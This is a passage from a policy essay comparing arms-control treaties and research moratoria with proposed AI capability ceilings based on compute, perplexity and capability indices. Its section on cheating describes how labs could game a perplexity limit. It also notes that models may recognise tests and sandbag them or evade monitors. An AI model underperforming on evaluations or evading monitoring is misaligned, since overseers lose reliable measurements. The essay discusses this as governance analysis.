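| Deployed warheads, 2010 | With inspections | Mostly, except bombers | Yes | For two countries | Expired in 2026 |

The things most closely tied to the danger are often the hardest to observe. Launchers were easy to see but were a poor measure of the threat. Warheads were a better measure, but checking them required people to visit missile bases. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to let inspectors check the warheads on individual missiles until the START I treaty of 1991, nearly two decades after SALT I. Even then, START I assigned each missile a set number of warheads, and only New START counted the actual number. The limits on Iran's uranium enrichment were both closely tied to the danger and readily observable, but they still collapsed for political reasons.

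The test ban doesn't fit this explanation well, because neither side could measure the other's yields well, yet both apparently kept to the limit. A simpler explanation is that they gave up little by complying. As missiles became more accurate, military planners had less use for multi-megaton warheads. The same reason could account for other successes, since the United States wasn't planning to build more silos in 1972 and the naval powers were short of money in 1922. If so, these treaties are weaker evidence that limits would hold for something governments and companies badly want.

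### Whether a number can stop weapons from improving

Most of these treaties capped weapons that the parties already had in large numbers, and they allowed modernization. Ceilings on AI would mainly restrict abilities that nobody has yet, so the closest precedents are the few limits on the quality of weapons rather than their number.

The Arms Control Association says the Threshold Test Ban prevents the testing of weapons above the fractional-megaton range, and the treaty did make it harder to develop a new generation of huge warheads with confidence. But designers could get around the limit by testing a warhead at reduced yield and calculating how it would perform at full yield. In the 1980s the United States introduced missile warheads of about 300 and 475 kilotons, well above the yield it could legally test.

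The naval limits worked better for a while. Britain and Japan had designed battleships with 18-inch guns before 1922, but no battleship with guns that large went to sea until the *Yamato*. Navies kept improving engines, armor and aiming equipment within the limits.

Missile defense is the strongest counterexample. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. The treaty also banned the development and testing of defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The United States closed its only site in 1976. Laboratory research continued, and the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the testing ban to allow space-based defenses, but neither country built a nationwide defense while the treaty lasted. The United States withdrew in 2002 to deploy one. Vladimir Putin later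 presented Russia's new nuclear-powered weapons as a response, which suggests that the treaty had also restrained competition in offensive weapons.

The technology made this limit easier to keep. Interceptors didn't work very well, so neither side was giving up a reliable shield. A national defense also needed enormous radars that took years to build. In 1983 the United States spotted an illegal one by satellite near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, before it was finished, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

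## Numerical ceilings proposed for AI

A ceiling on AI capability needs a measurable quantity, such as the tonnage used in the naval treaties. The main candidates are training compute, perplexity, and indices that combine many test results. OpenAI favors perplexity. But between 2023 and late 2025, the perplexity of its models hardly improved while the models became far more capable, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have restrained most of that progress. Training compute is easier for outsiders to check, and an index tracks the danger more closely, but developers could work around a limit on either.

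### Training compute in existing laws

Developers usually estimate the training compute of a language model by multiplying its number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on, and by six. For each token, each weight takes about two operations to make a prediction and four to calculate how the weight should be adjusted. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

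An inspector who doesn't know those figures can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time to estimate the total operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 of them reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month and 10²⁶ in a little under ten months.

Llama 3.1's training compute falls between two legal thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell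 the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

A company that does the required paperwork and testing may exceed either legal threshold, even a thousandfold. MIRI's draft treaty would set an actual ceiling, forbidding training runs of 10²⁴ operations or more, which is below both thresholds.

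California counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a company can't lower its total by moving compute from one stage of training to another. But a fixed compute limit still allows more capable models every year, because algorithms improve and models use more compute at inference. The main practical advantage of a compute limit is that developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before they start, so they can decide against a run that would exceed the limit.

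### How to calculate perplexity

An evaluator measures perplexity on text that the model did not train on, by looking up the probability that the model gave each token before seeing it. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, p_N for N tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and the perplexity is e^L. Researchers therefore also call the loss "log-perplexity".

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00. Their average, the loss, is 2.00, which gives a perplexity of about 7.4. This means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 7.4 tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate"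 a probability of 0.2 would have a loss of 1.54 and a perplexity of 4.6.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) makes the case for treating this as a measure of intelligence. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a program can store a likely token in very few bits but needs more for a surprising one. Pachocki argues that most other AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor on an enormous amount of data.

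In the same essay, OpenAI published its own models' losses for the first time, measured on code from its own codebase. Such code is much more predictable than ordinary prose.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Unnamed model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
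| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

In the last column, an early chatbot and a model that produces new mathematics differ by only ten percentage points. Most tokens in a program are easy to guess, so a small change in the average may reflect a large change on the few hard ones. This makes the number difficult to interpret in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

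### What OpenAI proposed in November 2026

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not exceed a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The next limit would then apply, with its own milestone.

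*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) includes a long extract that explains the urgency. Pachocki does not know what new abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and he admits that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects that by then current methods of checking a model's behavior will work less well and models will more often recognize when they are being tested. He therefore wants labs to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to challenge one another's arguments that the models are safe, before anyone uses them. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he thinks another rush of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027.

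Altman and Brockman took up the idea a week later, calling perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin reports that under their plan, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

They left out most of what an arms-control negotiator would ask for, including a number for the first limit, a body to check compliance and a penalty for breaking it. They also left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Several OpenAI employees told critics, fairly, that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Without one, nobody can yet say whether the limits would stop anything.

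### The faster fall in loss since February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the losses of 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. They fitted a line with one bend, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the bend in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

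At the new rate, OpenAI needs less than five months to go from 0.76 to 0.70, compared with nearly three years at the old rate. It needs about six months to reach 0.68. A common limit anywhere near that range would have to be in place very soon to restrain anyone.

Cotra and colleagues call the acceleration "very striking" and discuss what further data would help to interpret it. More data would be useful because the steep part of the line covers at most nine months and only some of the 13 models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data, and that its models switched to a different set of tokens partway through, which may distort the earlier comparisons. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement, partly because newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts this and takes the figures as further evidence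 that AI progress is speeding up.

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help show whether the improvement came from larger training runs or better methods. A limit on chips would have slowed the improvement if it came from larger runs. If better methods were responsible, a limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute, because a better pretraining method lowers the loss even with the same compute.

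### Indices that combine many tests

A single test is useful for only a few years. The newsletter Understanding AI follows the scores on MMLU, a popular set of exam questions from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 86.4 percent, and by 2025 GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so scores had almost no room left to rise, and companies stopped reporting them.

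The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by putting many tests on one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. If a model has capability C and a test has difficulty D, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Suppose a is 0.1 for two tests of difficulty 130 and 150. A model of capability 140 should score 73 percent on the easier one and 27 percent on the harder one. An evaluator who saw only the 27 percent could still work out that the capability was 140. New tests can therefore replace old ones without breaking the scale, and no model has to take them all. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* point out that the method also shows which tests have become too easy for a given model.

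The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score depends on those two. Scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with an interval from 149 to 157. The best score has recently risen by 16.6 points a year, so the interval covers nearly six months of progress. If the ceiling were 155, people could easily dispute whether GPT-5.2 was over it.

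According to *Epoch AI*, a companion set of notes, Anthropic's own version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. The notes warn against comparing Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch AI's because few tests link the internal data to the public data.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his figures, which appear here beside Epoch AI's public scores.

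| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128–130, depending on version |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, yet o1 scores more than 15 points higher, almost a year of progress at the recent rate. The difference is mostly reinforcement learning, which taught o1 to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic's tests are largely private, but the public index shows the same pattern for the OpenAI models, so the objection doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic.

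If labs had agreed in 2023 never to build a model with a loss below 0.89, they would have had to give up GPT-4.5 but could have built o3, which is 12 points more capable. GPT-5.2 might also have been allowed, since Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between it and GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Epoch AI found that the best index score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when the loss was nearly flat.

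This fits poorly with Pachocki's view that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression. That view fits 2026 better, when loss fell quickly and models began producing major mathematical results. Raschka plausibly reconciles the two periods by suggesting that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it. A limit on loss would then slow the supply of knowledge, while developers kept finding better uses for the knowledge models already contained.

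Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. He fitted a linear equation to data from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting a model's index score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued at a fixed loss (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent).

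If that carries over to the leading labs, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of AI progress. Halving it might be quite useful, as Ivanov notes, but it would slow progress without capping how far it goes. The true effect could easily be smaller, because the developers of the 19 models were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, companies would move researchers and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

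Kaplan considers that shift toward reinforcement learning a danger in itself, presumably because such training can teach a model to exploit flaws in how its outputs are scored, which is less of a worry in pretraining. A limit meant to allow more time for safety work could therefore push developers toward the kind of training that causes more of the safety problems.

He proposes instead to use several measures together, which would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has also begun publishing related figures about itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what people fear than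 a loss on held-out code, but an agreement that uses several needs a rule for combining them. Requiring labs to stop when any one measure crosses its limit leaves fewer ways around the agreement but causes more false alarms. If labs must stop only when every measure crosses its limit, a developer can avoid stopping by keeping just one below it.

### Tokens, private tests and cheating

Labs can't yet compare their models' losses, even if they report them honestly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose GPT-4 and another model predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If GPT-4 divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other model divides it into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and about 0.77. The other model would look more advanced than GPT-4 even though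 it is no better at prediction.

A simple remedy is to measure loss per character. If the passage has 400 characters, both models have a loss of 0.25 per character. Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that such a change would be easy. Davidmanheim accepts that but objects that people proposing a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

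Choosing the test text is a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and some code is harder to predict than other code, so according to oaoage, only the slopes of their curves are comparable. A common limit would require testing every model on the same text. But if labs knew the text in advance, they could adjust their training data so that their models did badly on it, so an outside body would probably have to write or collect fresh material for each test. That body would also need access to the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely release.

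A ceiling would also give companies a reason to make their models' scores look worse, whereas they now have a reason to inflate them. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities that matter. A crude method would be to move 10 percent of the probability in every prediction onto a meaningless token. This adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss, so a model with a true loss of 0.69 would appear to be at 0.795. The company could set its own software to ignore the token without losing any performance. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

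An inspector who saw the full predictions would catch the meaningless token at once. Subtler methods, such as changing the mix of training data or the format of the test, would be harder to distinguish from ordinary engineering choices. Davidmanheim still thinks the loss after pretraining is harder to game than most plausible measures. It may be harder to game than an index in particular, since a company could train a model to fail certain tests, and a model that recognized a test might underperform without anyone asking it to.

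### How the three quantities compare with limits on weapons

The table gives rough ratings on three of the conditions that helped limits on weapons to last.

| Quantity | Visible from outside? | Hard to substitute? | Close to the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, through chips and power use | No, because algorithms improve | Loosely, and less each year |
| Perplexity | Only with access to the raw model | No, because reinforcement learning continues | Partly |
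| Composite index | Yes for public models, with access for others | Mostly | Closer, but it measures general ability |

Compute, like the missile launchers limited by SALT I, is fairly easy to count but a poor measure of the threat. Perplexity is harder to observe and is a similarly poor measure. Reinforcement learning made o1 far more capable than GPT-4o at the same loss, much as multiple warheads (MIRVs) let the same number of missiles hit more targets.

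An index is more like a count of warheads because it measures what a model can do, however the developer achieved it. The score therefore reflects gains from both better algorithms and reinforcement learning. But two models with the same score may be good at different things, and skill at hacking or deceiving monitors matters much more for safety than skill at chemistry exams. A lab also learns a finished model's score only once the weights exist and somebody could steal them, whereas it can watch the loss fall during pretraining and stop at the limit.

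These quantities may work best in combination. Governments could use compute to find the training runs worth inspecting, and evaluators could use loss to decide when to pause a run for tests. Results on an index and on more specific tests of dangerous abilities would then determine whether the developer may continue. Under New START, inspectors similarly used satellites and notifications to decide where to look before they counted warheads up close.

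Stein-Perlman thinks limiting the capability of models is the wrong approach. Researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit held, and a rival that stole those methods could jump ahead and end the agreement. He would rather cap companies' compute or make them wait before deploying new models. He also doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that going past a limit is safe. If so, a ceiling that depends on a monitoring milestone could become an indefinite halt, or companies under commercial pressure could settle for a weaker milestone.

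## Past moratoria that set conditions for resuming

A ceiling that depends on a safety milestone is a kind of conditional moratorium, and both of Stein-Perlman's worries about such ceilings have come true in other fields. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling and promised a review by 1990, yet the ban is still in force. Influenza researchers who paused some experiments in 2012 decided for themselves when they had met the pause's aims. The recombinant DNA researchers who began a moratorium in 1974 did better. They resumed after seven months and kept the riskiest experiments on hold, mainly because they had found a way to contain the danger without first measuring it.

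### The parts of a conditional moratorium

Anyone designing a conditional moratorium has to settle several things:

- Trigger: the event or finding that makes people stop.
- Scope: which activities stop and which carry on.
- Clock: a date by which the moratorium lapses or somebody must review it.
- Exit criterion: what has to be true before work resumes.
- Judge: who decides whether it is true, and by what majority.
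- Enforcement: what happens to anyone who carries on regardless.
- Learning: the research people do during the pause to help them meet the exit criterion.

The condition for resuming work can be evidence that the danger is small, protection against it, or a procedure such as review by a new committee. Evidence is often the hardest to get, because the moratorium may forbid the experiments that would supply it. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, asking how anyone could find out the truth "without taking a minimum of risk". A procedure is easier to set up, but having one doesn't show that the work is safe.

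It also matters what happens if the judge can't reach a decision. If the moratorium then continues, people who oppose the activity only have to block a vote. If it lapses, people who want to resume only have to wait.

### Recombinant DNA, from the 1974 letter to the 1976 guidelines

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in some animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague worried that the tumor genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and persuaded Berg to hold off. By summer 1973 other researchers had put antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*, and scientists at a conference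 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks.

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they didn't already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before using other animal DNA, so most of molecular biology carried on. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated the risk.

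The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". The second condition turned out to be important because when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they still didn't know how dangerous the experiments were. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) says that evaluating the hazards had been extremely difficult. But the participants could agree on precautions matched to rough estimates of the risk.

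| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access | DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria | DNA from mammals |
| High | Air locks, showers on exit, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Extending antibiotic resistance in a virulent human pathogen |
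| Too high for now | None judged adequate | Toxin genes, or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens |

The most inventive precaution was to breed weakened bacteria that hardly survive outside a laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected these strains to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of such research, included the precaution in its guidelines of July 1976, which set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive in the environment.

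That still leaves a reason to limit the size of experiments. A dense culture has around a billion bacteria per milliliter, so about 100 bacteria would survive if 10 milliliters escaped, and about 100,000 if 10 liters did. The Asilomar participants put off cultures larger than 10 liters where the organisms might make something harmful.

The guidelines were easy to amend, and experience soon suggested that the dangers were minimal. NIH began loosening the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. In August 2026 it proposed replacing the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover all biohazards while removing "red tape for low-risk research".

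Several circumstances made the research easier to resume. Few laboratories could do it in 1974, so the leading researchers could meet in one place. NIH paid for the vast majority of projects and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the rules. No laboratory fell behind if its competitors also waited, and the National Library of Medicine says that everyone did. Laboratories also had no product to sell yet. A few years later, companies were racing to make human insulin in bacteria, and the NIH guidelines did not legally bind them.

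### Whether scientists should have judged themselves

Critics of Asilomar object that most of the people deciding whether to resume the research wanted to resume it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes the Yale researcher Francis Black, who warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973 that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay cancer research, and said "it behooves us to accept some risk". The 1975 participants included lawyers and 16 journalists, but hardly anyone representing laboratory technicians or people who lived near laboratories. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was unhappy enough with the result that in 1976 it halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied it.

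They also object that the organizers asked too narrow a question. The organizers kept to laboratory safety and largely set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. *A Controversy On Tape* lists other questions that were open at the time, including whether it was ethical to move genes between species at all.

The best defense of the narrow question is that the participants could answer it. They had the necessary expertise, and seven months would not have been enough to settle the ethics of altering human beings. They also made the precautions strictest at the beginning, which people who cared only about getting back to work would probably not have done. Governments were dealing with weapons separately, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).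 The public later gained a small role in overseeing the research, since NIH policy requires at least two outsiders on each institution's biosafety committee, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

This defense works fairly well for the safety rules. But part of Asilomar's good reputation comes from the experiments turning out to be harmless, which nobody at the conference knew would happen. If one of the permitted experiments had started an epidemic, people would probably remember the meeting as a warning against letting scientists regulate themselves.

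### The H5N1 pause of 2012

H5N1 bird flu kills many of the people it infects but rarely spreads between them. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made viruses that carried a key H5N1 protein and could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed its mind.

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals (news release reprinted in University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research, describe their safety measures and let governments review their policies. In February, a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had fully clarified the safety conditions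 for further work.

The authorities disagreed about those conditions. Canada wanted the highest level of containment for such viruses, while Dutch advisers accepted the next level down with extra precautions. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait for every country. Forty scientists declared the pause over in January 2013, after just over a year.

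CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that the United States and Japan were still reviewing their rules. Fouchier planned to resume his non-NIH-funded work within weeks, but Kawaoka had to wait for the American agencies. The funder could therefore hold back research even after the scientists had ended their own moratorium.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because no independent party had weighed the risks against the benefits. *Nature* also regretted the lack of an independent assessment in an editorial. The researchers had largely met the aims they chose, but those aims did not require them to learn how dangerous the viruses were.

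### US funding pauses since 2014

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. This research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The pause stopped 21 projects, though NIH later exempted ten of them. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and officials commissioned a long risk assessment in the meantime.

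The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals. Reason (2025) reports that critics said neither the pause nor later policies had restrained the most dangerous experiments. One disputed project put fragments of bat coronaviruses into MERS. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, reports that NIH managers flagged the project, but then they and an NIH committee decided the pause didn't apply to it. The review panel had a similar weakness, because it saw only the projects that a funding agency sent it and received very few.

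President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025. NIH suspended the affected projects "at least until implementation of the new policy" and refused to consider exceptions, according to a notice it issued that June. The order gave officials 120 days to write the policy, but they took over 14 months.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released on 20 July 2026, permanently bars federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Research that might produce such an outcome can go ahead if an independent review body finds that it falls outside the ban. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

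The suspension ends once agencies have published guidance and set up the review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets a 120-day deadline for the guidance, which would have fallen on 17 November, although another passage allows 180 days. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still described the research as paused and the guidance as pending.

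The new policy is much broader than the 2014 pause because it covers any harmful biological agent instead of three kinds of virus. That makes it harder to evade by switching viruses, but it also restricts more ordinary research. According to the Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (roughly, "new US rules on high-risk pathogen research divide scientists", 2026), officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the wording is so vague that the policy could be too loose or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a warning from the American Society for Microbiology that stopping this research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

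### Nuclear tests: a moratorium that collapsed and one that lasted

By 1958 radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world. That summer, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. The United States and Britain stopped testing at the end of October, and the Soviet Union followed after two more tests in early November. The three countries meant to refrain from testing while they negotiated a permanent, verifiable ban.

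During the pause, American scientists found that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavern. These findings made a treaty harder to reach. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

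The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. It exploded more than 50 in about two months, including the largest ever. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks but didn't start a major series in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviets had evidently prepared during the talks, which gave them a head start when they broke the moratorium. Two years later, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, which avoided the dispute over how to tell small explosions from earthquakes.

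In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American nuclear tests. The law then allowed up to 15 more tests, mainly to check safety and reliability, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the moratorium and never conducted any of the 15 tests. China tested a bomb in October 1993, but the United States did not resume testing. By late 2025 it had gone 33 years without a nuclear explosion, although President Trump had just called for tests "on an equal basis" with other countries.

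By 1992 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union had just broken up, so the United States had much less to gain from another test than either country did in 1961. The government also paid the weapons laboratories billions of dollars a year to check old warheads with computer simulations and experiments that produced no nuclear chain reaction. This gave the people most likely to demand new tests other work, and the laboratory directors could certify each year that the warheads still worked.

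### Whaling

By the 1970s whalers had hunted several species almost to extinction, and the International Whaling Commission had repeatedly set catch limits too high. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. They promised to assess the effects on whale populations by 1990 and to consider new limits.

The commission's scientists devised a cautious formula for setting catch limits when population estimates are uncertain. When the commission didn't adopt it in 1993, the chair of its scientific committee resigned in protest. The commission accepted the formula in principle in 1994, but members then wanted a system of inspections before anyone used it, and they never agreed on one. Many governments had by then come to oppose whaling even where it wouldn't endanger a species.

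Lifting the moratorium on commercial whaling takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In 2018 Japan proposed a way to resume whaling, but the proposal got 27 of the 51 votes it needed, with 41 against. Japan left the commission the following year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway, which had formally objected to the moratorium, resumed in 1993, and Iceland rejoined the commission in 2002 on terms that let it do the same. Whalers kill far fewer whales than they once did, but the countries keenest on whaling no longer hunt under the commission's limits.

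### What went with resumption, collapse and permanence

| Moratorium | Length | Exit criterion | Who judged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 7 months | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Scientists at Asilomar, then NIH | Orderly resumption, with rules that later loosened |
| H5N1 research, 2012 | 12 months | Governments clarify safety conditions | The researchers | Resumption in some countries before others |
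| US pathogen funding, 2014 | 38 months | A new federal policy | US government | Resumption with reviews of individual projects |
| US pathogen funding, 2025 | Over 18 months by mid-November 2026 | Agency guidance and a review body | US government | Still paused, with some work permanently barred |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 34 months | A treaty that each side could verify | Each government for itself | Collapse |
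| US nuclear tests, 1992 | 33 years by late 2025 | At first a date, later a test-ban treaty | President and Congress | Indefinite |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | 40 years | A scientific assessment and new catch limits | Three-quarters of votes cast | Indefinite, though some countries opted out |

Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but some patterns are plausible. Research resumed in an orderly way when the people involved wanted to continue, could agree on precautions, and depended on a funder that could enforce them. The recombinant DNA researchers met all three conditions. The H5N1 researchers lacked a common funder, so they restarted at different times.

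The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed because each government could leave when it liked and gained by leaving first. The type of technology can't fully explain the collapse, since a later American moratorium on nuclear testing lasted for decades once testing had become less valuable.

Whether a moratorium becomes permanent seems to depend as much on what happens by default as on the conditions set for ending it. The whaling commission's scientists did most of what the 1982 decision required, but a minority of just over a quarter could still keep the ban in place. American presidents found it easier to continue the pause in nuclear testing than to end it.

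Planned dates were a poor guide to how long a moratorium would last. The recombinant DNA researchers held their meeting in February 1975, as planned, but the H5N1 pause lasted six times as long as intended, the nine-month break in American nuclear testing became decades, and the whaling review due by 1990 led to no new catch limits. A deadline has more force if the moratorium ends automatically unless whoever judges the conditions renews it, but then work may resume before anyone has shown that it is safe. Negotiators who fear an unsafe restart more than an endless ban should therefore make continuation the default, and expect that the ban may outlast the reasons for it.

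## Pauses proposed and tried in AI

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back the training of new models for short periods in the second half of 2026. Each company decided for itself why to stop and when it was safe to continue, as the influenza researchers had in 2012. Others have proposed much longer pauses with outside judges, but nobody yet knows how to test most of their conditions for ending one.

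### The appeals of 2023 and 2025

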